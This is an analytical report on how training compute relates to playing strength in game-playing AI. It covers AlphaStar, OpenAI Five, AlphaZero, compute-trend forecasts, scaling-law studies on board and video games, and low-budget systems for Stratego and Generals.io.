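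Simulated years are also hard to compare. DeepMind gave no figure for the final AlphaStar, though bit-tech quotes it as saying that each agent in an early version played up to 200 years in 14 days. The range in the table is calculated from the final system's pace. Its learners processed about 50,000 steps a second per agent, and the agent acted every 0.37 seconds on average, so 44 days of training comes to about 2,200 years. The true figure may be half that, because the system used all its data twice. A year of StarCraft at this rate contains about a third as many decisions as a year of Dota at OpenAI Five's 7.5 a second. Tencent counted each hero separately to reach its 500 years, whereas OpenAI counted each game once to reach its 45,000.

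Go has no set pace, so the total playing time of AlphaZero's 21 million training games depends on the speed assumed. The games add up to about 20 years of play at AlphaZero's training speed of 0.2 seconds a move. If people played them at four hours a game, they would take nearly 10,000 years.

### The 2018 trend

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. The doubling time had been about two years between 1959 and 2012. OpenAI attributed the change partly to better chips but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Up to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2016, very large batches and methods such as AlphaGo Zero's, in which thousands of machines can play separate games, removed much of the earlier limit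 on using chips in parallel.

OpenAI plotted results that were relatively well known, "used a lot of compute for their time", and came with enough detail for an estimate. The sample therefore shows the upper end of training compute, not the typical amount. Game-playing agents used little compute at first. DQN, the 2013 Atari-playing agent also in the sample, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet. Four years later, AlphaGo Zero used more than 60 million times as much as DQN.

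AlphaGo Zero strongly influences how the trend looks. The headline doubling time of 3.4 months follows from the two endpoints alone, since training compute grew by a factor of 300,000 in the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Growth before 2017 was about as fast, with a doubling time of 3.5 months up to Google's 2016 translation system, which used 79 petaflop/s-days. But AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master then used over ten times more compute than any earlier system, according to Rahman and colleagues, and the next model of similar size that they found came out in 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the record would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by then.

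### The forecast that costs would end it

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked how long such growth could last. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's cloud, assuming the chips ran at full speed, and extended the 3.4-month doubling trend. On that trend, training the largest model would take just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. The cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, in October 2022, and US GDP in June 2026.

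Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last of those dates would move only to May 2027, because demand on the trend doubles seven times as fast. CSET also considered the supply of chips and estimated that by December 2025, one model on the trend would have occupied every accelerator in every cloud data centre for three years. A third obstacle was coordination, since the largest models no longer fitted on one chip and their parts had to exchange results constantly.

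Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already. GPT-3 was less than a fifth of the size their trend line predicted for its date. This is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that growth had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3. They expected later progress to depend more on better algorithms, and advised governments to put more effort into training and attracting researchers.

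Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. Epoch AI's table lists 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is about 1/80 of what the trend predicted. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the predicted amount. At the prices Lohn and Musser used, training Grok 4 would have cost $2.6 billion, still less than the laser laboratory cost.

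Training compute nevertheless kept growing very fast. Epoch AI reports that it grew fivefold a year for leading language models, with a likely range of four to six, which means it doubled every 5.2 months. Lohn and Musser had shown that growth of more than tenfold a year was impossible to sustain, but growth at about half that rate was still possible, and companies were willing to pay for it. Epoch estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

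The game projects used little compute by current standards. Grok 4's training run, the largest whose size is publicly known, used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, 4,500 times as much as AlphaStar and 7,500 times as much as OpenAI Five. Rahman and colleagues calculated that 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars at late-2023 cloud prices. About a hundred Nvidia H100 GPUs, a 2022 model, can perform that much computation in two months. Repeating AlphaStar would still require tens of thousands of CPU cores to run the game.

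A further slowdown is likely at some point. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only while companies use more of their chips for each run, run them for longer or take a larger share of world supply. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting for data centres, power plants and chip factories. It also expects training runs to reach their longest sensible length, about nine months, around 2027. On its November 2026 dashboard, however, Epoch AI says that growth in training compute and costs appears set to continue through 2030.

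### What the trend can say about a constraint

The rising compute of record-setting systems shows how much laboratories chose to use. It does not show that smaller runs would have failed, and the game projects give several reasons to doubt that they would have.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each used roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute, although the games differ enormously in length and the three teams used quite different methods. The totals are uncertain and do not all cover the same work, but it would still be a coincidence if three such different games needed nearly the same amount of compute. More probably, the figure reflects how much compute a well-funded laboratory could assemble in those years, and the teams trained until they had used it or were satisfied with the result.

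Some of the compute also went toward improving agents beyond the original goal. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training. AlphaStar was already in the top 0.5% of players after 27 of its 44 days, and the remaining 17 days took it into the top 0.15%. That moved it from about 450th to about 135th among the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. The real gain may have been smaller, because DeepMind had to end the earlier test while the agent's rating was still climbing, after players worked out which account it was using. The extra compute made AlphaStar stronger, but 60% of the total would have been enough to produce a very strong player.

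Later developments also suggest that compute was not the main limit on game-playing. Compute became much cheaper, yet Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP after 2017. (Epoch's current figure for AlphaStar would put it just above that threshold.) Research on games continued, including DeepMind's DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, but the record budgets went to language models. AI systems had already beaten top players at the best-known games, and language models brought in customers.

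The best argument that compute does limit AI progress is how much companies now pay for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A high price and a persistent shortage are two signs one would expect if compute were a binding constraint. But companies also use these chips to serve customers, so the shortage could exist even if researchers had all the compute they could use well. This evidence also concerns language models in 2026, so it does not show that a lack of compute was holding back game-playing AI in 2017.

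Growth in ability has not closely tracked growth in compute either. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch describes training compute as growing at a steady fivefold a year over the same period. The new training method therefore seems to have more than doubled the pace of improvement without a matching acceleration in compute, although it may have worked only because models were already large.

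## Controlled experiments on compute, experience and playing strength

Researchers train many agents that differ in only one respect and compare them to find out what a project would have achieved with different data or with more or less compute. This would be too expensive with agents the size of OpenAI Five, so the experiments use shorter runs, smaller networks or simpler games, and it is often unclear how far the results apply to large projects.

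### OpenAI Five's small-scale tests

Berner and colleagues ran a series of tests on the normal five-player game, each lasting about a week and using batches an eighth the size of Rerun's. Each run changed one setting from a common baseline. The team counted how many versions of the parameters a run went through, at 32 updates per version, before it first reached a chosen TrueSkill rating T:

speedup(T) = versions the baseline needed to reach T ÷ versions the changed run needed to reach T

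A speedup of 2 means the changed run needed half as many updates. The team used ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175. For comparison, a hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs rated about 105, and the agent that beat OG rated 254.

With a batch eight times larger, training reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster, but the speedup was smaller at lower ratings. OpenAI estimated that Rerun would have taken at least five months instead of two with the baseline's batch size.

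In one of two other tests on the quality of the training data, the team put a queue between the simulators and the optimizers so that data arrived late. They measured staleness as M − N, where N is the parameter version that generated the data and M is the version the optimizers were updating when they used it. Data about eight versions old slowed learning markedly, although eight versions take only a few minutes in a run that lasts months. A run that waited for data from the latest version learned about as much per update as the baseline but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

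The other test varied sample reuse, the rate at which the optimizers consume data divided by the rate at which the simulators supply it. Using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With a target of eight uses, which came to about 6.3 in practice, the agent levelled off below a rating of 75, well short of the hand-written bot. Supplying more data than the optimizers could use helped slightly. The optimizers picked data at random, so even at an average of one use, they used some pieces twice and others not at all.

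Berner and colleagues concluded that "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed". The staleness test supports this fairly well, because the queue delayed the data without changing the number of machines. OpenAI got fresh data mainly through engineering, so skill made the same hardware more productive.

The reuse test is weaker support. To make the optimizers reuse data, the team used fewer simulators and fewer of the GPUs that choose actions, so these runs had less compute as well as worse data. Fewer simulators also meant fewer games running at once and therefore less varied data, which may account for some of the harm. Those two groups of machines made up about 60% of OpenAI Five's costs, so halving them would cut the hourly bill by about 30%, but if training then took twice as long, the total bill would rise by about 40%. In a game with a simulator, the result mostly shows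 how to divide a budget between playing and learning.

All these tests covered only early training. The agent that beat OG had a rating of 254, more than nine steps of 8.3 points above 175, and each step means beating the previous level in 80% of games. The team ran most settings only once and judged the noise from four baseline runs, which differed by about two points. They did not retune the learning rate for each test, and a lower one might have made reuse less harmful. The results are specific to Proximal Policy Optimization, which learns best from play by the current policy. Berner and colleagues took the harm from reuse as a sign of how inefficiently their methods learned from experience.

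Two further tests changed the agent's objective, which needed no extra machines. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing reached a rating of 155, though much more slowly than one with hand-picked rewards. The team also trained an already skilled agent to give more weight to rewards further in the future. Its win rate against its earlier version rose as the time horizon grew from three minutes towards twelve, with diminishing gains. This is one of the few tests that provide evidence about later training, because it started from a skilled agent.

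### Playing strength and compute in board games

Board games need little enough compute for researchers to train hundreds of agents and fit a scaling law to the results. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the compute. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

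For each board size, Jones plotted the best Elo rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. Agents trained with the least compute played no better than at random. With more compute, ratings rose steadily on every board size, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until the agents played perfectly. Jones checked for perfect play by comparing them with a program that makes no mistakes on these boards. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time.

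Jones points out that a simple contest gives the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Hex agents might similarly collect strategies in proportion to their compute, with the player who has the best one winning, but Jones thinks the matching odds could be a coincidence.

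The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size. Jones's fitted line gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for the 9 × 9 board, which took a single gaming GPU under three hours. If the same factor held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, some thirty times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. This extrapolates far beyond the small boards used to fit the line, but it shows how quickly a slightly harder game can exceed a compute budget. Jones did find that results on smaller boards predicted those on larger ones well, so researchers with little money can learn something about problems they cannot afford to attempt.

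Training compute can also be reduced, without losing playing strength, by letting the agent search longer before each move. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons and trained every agent six times from different random starting points. They also explained that if Elo rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, then playing strength grows as a power of compute, the usual form of scaling law, with an exponent equal to that amount divided by 400. This follows because, if each player i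 has a strength γ<sub>i</sub> and its expected score against player j is γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>), its Elo rating is 400 × log<sub>10</sub> γ<sub>i</sub>.

In both Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. When compute was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Jones's slope for Hex corresponds to a compute exponent of about 1.3, so playing strength rose much faster with compute in that game. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggest it may be due to the type of game or to the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

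The two exponents also determine the best network size for a given compute budget. Strength has to grow as both N<sup>0.88</sup> and C<sup>0.55</sup>, where N is the number of parameters and C is compute, so N grows as C<sup>0.55/0.88</sup>, or about C<sup>0.62</sup>. The sizes of the best agents at each budget matched this prediction. With ten times the compute, the best network was about four times larger and trained on about two and a half times as much play. Training a network until it stopped improving used compute that would have been better spent on a larger network.

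On this basis, Neumann and Gros suggest that DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute spent on them. Both programs improved very little late in training, as one would expect if their networks were too small. But Go is far more complex than Connect Four, and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network also plays faster, which matters when the program has limited time for each move. If Neumann and Gros are right, AlphaZero's method could have reached the same strength with less compute than the published totals.

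### Dividing a budget between network size and experience

An agent in a single-player game has no opponents from which to calculate an Elo rating, and its score may be a poor measure of progress. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, give the example of StarPilot, a shooting game. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20. Its score therefore rises unevenly with compute, even when learning is steady.

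Their solution was to measure performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the smallest amount of training compute with which a network of any size, trained in the same way, reaches the same average score. They measured this for three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels, for a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and for a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. With I for intrinsic performance, N for the number of parameters and E for the number of steps the agent has played, their law is

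I<sup>−β</sup> = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>a</sup> + (E<sub>c</sub>/E)<sup>b</sup>

The other symbols are positive constants that depend on the game and the training method. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. If one term is much larger, increasing the input that reduces the smaller term barely helps.

The best division of a budget follows from this law. Training compute is proportional to N × E, so in suitable units E = C/N. On a fixed budget, a larger network shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where a slight change in N makes the two effects cancel, which happens when

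a × (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>a</sup> = b × (E<sub>c</sub>N/C)<sup>b</sup>

Collecting the powers of N shows that N<sup>a+b</sup> is proportional to C<sup>b</sup>. The best network size therefore grows as C to the power b/(a + b), and the best amount of experience as C to the power a/(a + b). In the hard version of StarPilot, a was 0.453 and b was 0.533, which gives an exponent of 0.54 for the network. With ten times the compute, the agent should have a network 3.5 times as large and play 2.9 times as long.

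Hilton and colleagues found exponents for network size between about 0.40 and 0.65 for Procgen, and about 0.76 for Dota 2. They warned against relying on the exact values because they did not tune a separate training run for each compute budget. For language models, more careful tuning had lowered a similar exponent from 0.73 to 0.50, and they thought the true value might be close to 0.5 everywhere.

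This uncertainty greatly affects extrapolations to large projects. The largest Dota network in the fit had 2.1 million parameters, which was the best size for about 0.035 petaflop/s-days of compute. Extrapolating from that point to OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days gives a best size of about 4.3 billion parameters with an exponent of 0.76, or about 310 million with an exponent of 0.5. The corresponding part of OpenAI Five had 134 million parameters. The five-player game may follow a different law, but both exponents suggest that OpenAI could have used a larger network and less play.

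Hilton and colleagues used the same law to estimate how much experience a larger network can replace. They calculated that in StarPilot, an infinitely large network would match the final performance of their largest one in about half as many steps. If that is right, using more compute to enlarge the network could save at most about half the experience their largest network needed to reach that performance, and any further saving would have to come from a better method.

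Hilton and colleagues also included the compute needed to run the simulator in their calculation. They found that it is usually inefficient to use a network that takes much less compute to run than the game, because a larger network would learn more from each step of play. OpenAI's decision to use most of its extra hardware for a larger network fits this finding, because Dota was slow to simulate.

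The games differed much more in how much play a network of a given size needed than in their exponents. To use compute efficiently, a Dota network had to train for about 2,000 times as many steps as a digit-labelling network of the same size. Hilton and colleagues suspected that the delay between actions and rewards explained much of this gap. They tested this on the digit task by making the algorithm credit each action for rewards further in the future, which added noise. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the delay. But the digit task requires no exploration, so the test leaves out another reason long games are hard to learn.

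### Predicting larger runs

The studies of Hex, AlphaZero and Procgen mostly fitted laws to completed runs. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such laws could predict the results of larger runs. They used Starpilot again, along with Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through a series of levels. They trained the agents with A2C, a simple algorithm from 2016 that learns directly from the policy's own play without planning ahead.

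Elo was adapted to single-player games to get a smoother measure than the score. Every agent played the same 1,024 generated levels, and in each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level counted as the winner. Each agent's Elo rating was calculated from the resulting win rates, with random play set to zero.

They first tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on four network sizes at each of several small budgets, and fitted laws for the best settings. They then used those settings to train networks of many sizes at budgets from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, ten times for each size, and fitted laws for the best size and the best rating. They compared the predictions with new runs at 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. In the table, C is training compute in FLOP, and network size is the compute spent on each frame (M in the identity C = M × D).

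| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Law for the best Elo | 240.97 × log<sub>10</sub> C − 3186 | 223.86 × log<sub>10</sub> C − 1987 |
| Law for the best FLOP per frame | 5.3 × C<sup>0.44</sup> | 0.53 × C<sup>0.43</sup> |
| Best FLOP per frame at 10<sup>18</sup>: predicted, measured | 4.85 × 10<sup>8</sup>, 3.69 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 2.73 × 10<sup>7</sup>, 2.65 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
| Elo at 10<sup>18</sup>: predicted, measured | 1,151.5, 1,110.7 | 2,043.0, 2,087.5 |
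| Elo at 10<sup>19</sup>: predicted, measured | 1,392.5, 1,312.3 | 2,266.8, 2,185.9 |

At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the predicted ratings were off by about 40 to 45 points, equivalent to about six percentage points in expected score between two agents. Starpilot's predicted network size was 31% too high, but this hardly mattered because networks somewhat larger or smaller than the best size played almost as well. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, both agents fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings, or about 11 percentage points in expected score. The laws were therefore useful for planning a run a hundred times larger than the runs used to fit them, but they overestimated how well the resulting agents would play.

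The raw score was much harder to predict. In Starpilot, a law fitted to the average score described the small runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. However, Elo only compares agents with one another, so a prediction that the next agent will be 200 points stronger does not show which parts of the game it will be able to play.

The Craftax law shows how much strength compute buys. Take two agents, one trained with 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the other with 10<sup>18</sup>:

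- At 10<sup>17</sup>, the predicted Elo is 223.86 × 17 − 1987, or about 1,819.
- At 10<sup>18</sup>, it is 223.86 × 18 − 1987, or about 2,042.

The difference is about 224 points. The stronger agent's expected score is 1/(1 + 10<sup>−224/400</sup>), or about 0.78, so it should do better on about 78% of levels, counting ties as half. Doubling the compute adds only 67 points, for an expected score of about 60%. To reach 90%, an agent would need about 50 times as much compute as the other.

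Under this law, rating rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in rating takes ten times as much compute as the last. A better method can therefore replace a lot of compute. At Craftax's slope, a method that reaches the same level with a fifth of the compute, as Rerun did in Dota 2, would add about 156 rating points at any compute budget.

The law for network size also fixes the number of frames, which is C divided by 0.53 × C<sup>0.43</sup>, or about 1.9 × C<sup>0.57</sup>. With ten times the compute, the network should use 2.7 times as much compute per frame and play 3.7 times as many frames, so somewhat more of the increase goes to experience. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the published law gives a network using about 7.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP per frame and about 128 billion frames. The actual run used 135 billion frames, and most of the difference probably comes from rounding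 in the published figures.

That run scored 54.0% on Craftax, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result, which used 4 billion frames. Zheng and colleagues optimized for compute efficiency rather than data efficiency, and their run used about 34 times as many frames. The comparison doesn't show that their agent learned more from each frame, and the earlier system might also have improved a great deal with more play.

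Each training run used about 1/6,700 of the compute that OpenAI reported for OpenAI Five. One H100 GPU can do the arithmetic for a run in less than a day, and any well-equipped university group could have afforded it. A very fast simulator, careful tuning and much longer training were enough to more than double the earlier record with a ten-year-old algorithm, so the price of compute was not what had held that record down.

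Extra compute may also have started to improve playing strength by less in Craftax. The best rating rose by only 98 points between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while the law predicts 224 for a tenfold increase. Part of the gap arose because the agents at 10<sup>18</sup> did better than predicted. The team also trained only one network size at 10<sup>19</sup>. Testing another compute budget would help show whether returns were really falling.

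The next table puts the results for different games side by side.

| Game | Study | Elo gained from ten times the compute | Growth in best network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | about 500 | no law fitted |
| Connect Four | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 4.2 times |
| Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 4.3 times |
| StarPilot, easy and hard | Hilton and colleagues | used intrinsic performance | 4.5 and 3.5 times |
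| Dota 2, one against one | Hilton and colleagues | used intrinsic performance | 5.8 times |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 2.8 times |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 2.7 times |

In every game, agents got stronger with more compute while the method stayed the same, as we would expect if compute were the main limit. But the gains are hard to compare across games, because Elo ratings only measure an agent's chance of beating other agents at the same game. The two studies of Starpilot also disagree about how fast the network should grow as compute increases. They used different algorithms, and Zheng and colleagues tuned the training for each compute budget, so these exponents reflect both the game and the training method.

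### When larger networks do worse

In Craftax, the best network size generally rose with compute, but it fell between two of the lower budgets. Zheng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger network and found that the larger one did better at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, the smaller one at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and the larger one again at 10<sup>15</sup>. They left the 10<sup>14</sup> results out when fitting Craftax's laws for batch size and learning rate.

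Their explanation is that agents learn to fight first because the dungeon is hard to reach. The way down to it from the first level lies inside a mountain, but it is always open, whereas on most levels the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next. When agents later discover the dungeon, which brings more reward, they head straight for it and stop fighting, although fighting would still earn them points.

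The team conjectures that an agent needs a larger network to add a new skill to its old ones, but benefits little from the extra size when it replaces one skill with another, because it can reuse the capacity it already has. On a fixed compute budget, the smaller network also plays more frames, so it has the advantage during the switch. The agents' records support this explanation. Up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, the agents almost never entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> they had begun to enter it while avoiding fights. The team links the explanation to a known problem called ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

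For this reason, Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment. The reversal came from how Craftax's rewards interact with the learning algorithm, and a different game or algorithm might produce no reversal or a worse one. Their results cover two games and one algorithm, and they leave open whether the laws hold for agents that plan ahead or that learn by estimating the value of each action.

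*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports a more lasting reversal in AlphaZero agents trained on Checkers and Oware, a board game in which players capture each other's seeds. Ratings rose with network size, as in Connect Four, but beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse.

In both games, captures gradually empty the board, so many different games end in the same few positions. These endgame positions are therefore among the most common in the training data. They matter little, though, because the program's search can find the right move without much help from the network. The larger Oware networks evaluated endgames more accurately than the smaller ones but openings less accurately. The largest network's evaluations of openings improved early in training and then got worse, as if it was forgetting what it had learned.

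Neumann and Gros suggest that endgame positions are hard to forget because their outcomes are already settled, while the correct judgement of an opening keeps changing as the agents improve. They have not proved this, and removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem. The large networks still had room to improve, since Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Someone who had tested only small networks would have expected larger ones to play better, and would have used the extra compute to train a weaker player.

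## Later systems that reached top play on small budgets

Small teams have since spent a few thousand dollars to train agents that beat the best human players at difficult games. These projects help show how much of the early spending was necessary. The most useful case is the board game Stratego. DeepMind trained an agent for it with about a thousand TPUs, and six researchers at four universities later trained one with sixteen GPUs.

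### Two attempts at Stratego

Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. A poker program can consider all 1,326 hands a Texas hold'em player might hold, but Stratego has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of pieces.

DeepMind's agent, DeepNash, published in 2022, won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) doubt that this shows much about how it would do against top players. Only 25 people appear in the site's final ranking for that year, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

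Sokota and colleagues' agent, Ataraxos, played 20 games against one of those players, Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. The series lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew he could exploit any he found repeatedly because the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

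| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 third-generation TPUs | 16 H100 GPUs, then 4 for a second network |
| Training time | two to three months | 7 days, then 4 days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

Sokota and colleagues put their main training run at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's compute cost, 1/30 of its games and 1/100 of its training examples. The cost ratio is the least certain of the three, because the figure for DeepNash's training time comes from one developer's memory. The two programs have never played each other. DeepMind declined a match because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

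Even so, DeepNash was apparently the weaker agent, although it was trained with far more compute. DeepMind could probably have improved it by training it for longer, but a shortage of compute does not explain why it fell short of the best players, since a much smaller run with a different method surpassed them.

### Learning from fewer games

Self-play is unstable in games with hidden information. Bluffing works until opponents start to call, and then honest play works better until they stop calling. AlphaStar needed a league of opponents, which took a lot of compute to train, to escape such cycles. Ataraxos trains only against its current self and uses a mathematical penalty to damp the cycles.

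In simplified form, each update looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average value of the moves π chooses) − α × KL(π, random play) − β × KL(π, old policy)

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first penalty pulls the agent towards random play, which stops it from settling too early on a predictable strategy. The second keeps each update small, as do other parts of the training, such as the learning rate.

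The main innovation was to match the strength of the pull towards randomness to the size of the updates. Ataraxos starts with a strong pull and large updates, so it improves quickly while the pull keeps the cycles under control. Both shrink as training continues. The agent's play remained undeveloped when the team reduced the pull too slowly. If they reduced it too fast, the agent improved rapidly but then lost its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit.

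The team also discarded most of the data. For each move, the training program estimated the advantage, or how much better or worse the move was than the agent's usual play in that position. Ataraxos trained only on moves where this difference was large in either direction. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The agent also learned more from the same amount of play, which surprised the team.

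In tests with three runs each, removing the filter, the learning-rate schedule or the gradual weakening of the pull materially affected performance. The team did not retune the other settings after each removal, so the tests may overstate how much performance a system designed without one of these components would lose. Compute also mattered. When the team did not spread training across several GPUs, the agent improved along a similar curve but at a much lower Elo.

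Ataraxos also uses compute during play. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible continuations from those predictions before choosing a move. This search takes about 1.3 seconds a move on one H100 and raises Elo from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty for departing from the trained policy, search instead lowers Elo from 2,095 to 1,733, because it exploits quirks of the agent's own network that other opponents do not share. DeepNash made almost no use of search, so part of the difference in strength between the two agents comes from compute that is not counted in the training figures.

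The saving does not seem limited to Stratego. Using the same techniques, the team set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and for the two-player version it used about a hundredth of the previous best system's compute. Related agents beat three leading human players at a shorter form of Stratego and the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game.

### Generals.io and GPU-based simulators

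Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture each other's base. Players see only the squares next to their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained from random play on four H200 GPUs for seven days. At a price similar to what Sokota and colleagues paid, that would cost around $2,000.

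The agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The community considers the first of these players the best of all time. Straka and colleagues also used six methods to recalculate everyone's ratings from the ladder's 173,776 games. The agent came first under all six, although the method that gave most weight to recent games showed a 25% chance that another player was at least as strong.

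An earlier version of Straka's Generals.io agent had reached only the top 25. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) explains that that version's simulator ran on CPUs at about 3,500 steps a second, so the GPU spent most of its time waiting for games. To make up for the shortage of training games, Straka had started the agent on human games, added hand-designed rewards and trained it against a pool of its earlier versions, but the new agent used none of these methods.

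The new simulator runs entirely on the GPU, along with the policy and the training code, so no data has to travel between processors. It represents thousands of boards as large arrays of numbers and applies the rules to all of them at once. Straka and colleagues measured the contribution of the rewritten code and the new chip separately:

- The old simulator reached 8,800 frames a second on a 64-thread CPU server.
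- The new one reached 684,000 on the same server, 78 times as many.
- On one H200 GPU, the new one reached 42.8 million, another 63 times as many.

That speed is far more than training needs. The published settings imply that the final run used about 40 billion frames, or about 66,000 a second across all four GPUs. (Straka gives 260 billion time steps, which does not match those settings.) Simulating those frames would take roughly half an hour of the week with 512 games running at once on each GPU, as in training. The networks accounted for nearly all the rest. The old simulator would have needed about eight 64-thread servers to supply the same frames in a week, which many universities could have provided. The rewrite greatly reduced the hardware one student needed, but the task did not depend on a 4,900-fold speedup.

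A simulator also has to follow the rules exactly, or the agent may learn strategies that fail in the real game. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and every square matched the official version after every turn.

### Which ingredients mattered

The Generals.io tests cover several of the choices that Ataraxos's developers made. The filter that discards uninformative moves again helped a great deal, making agents 150 to 250 Elo points stronger on average after 24 hours of training on one GPU. In this game, however, agents learned about equally fast per frame with or without the filter. It helped because it shortened each round of training, from about 20 seconds to about 9 when the team kept only a quarter of the moves, so the agent could play more games in the same time. Results at that setting were erratic, and one of its five runs ended below every run without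 the filter.

Averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds gave a stronger player than using the latest parameters. The advantage averaged 65 Elo points after early training and was still 32 at the end. Averaging takes almost no compute, and Straka and colleagues note that the papers on AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and DeepNash do not discuss it. The precise shape of the schedules mattered less than Sokota and colleagues' results suggested, though this conclusion rests on only three runs.

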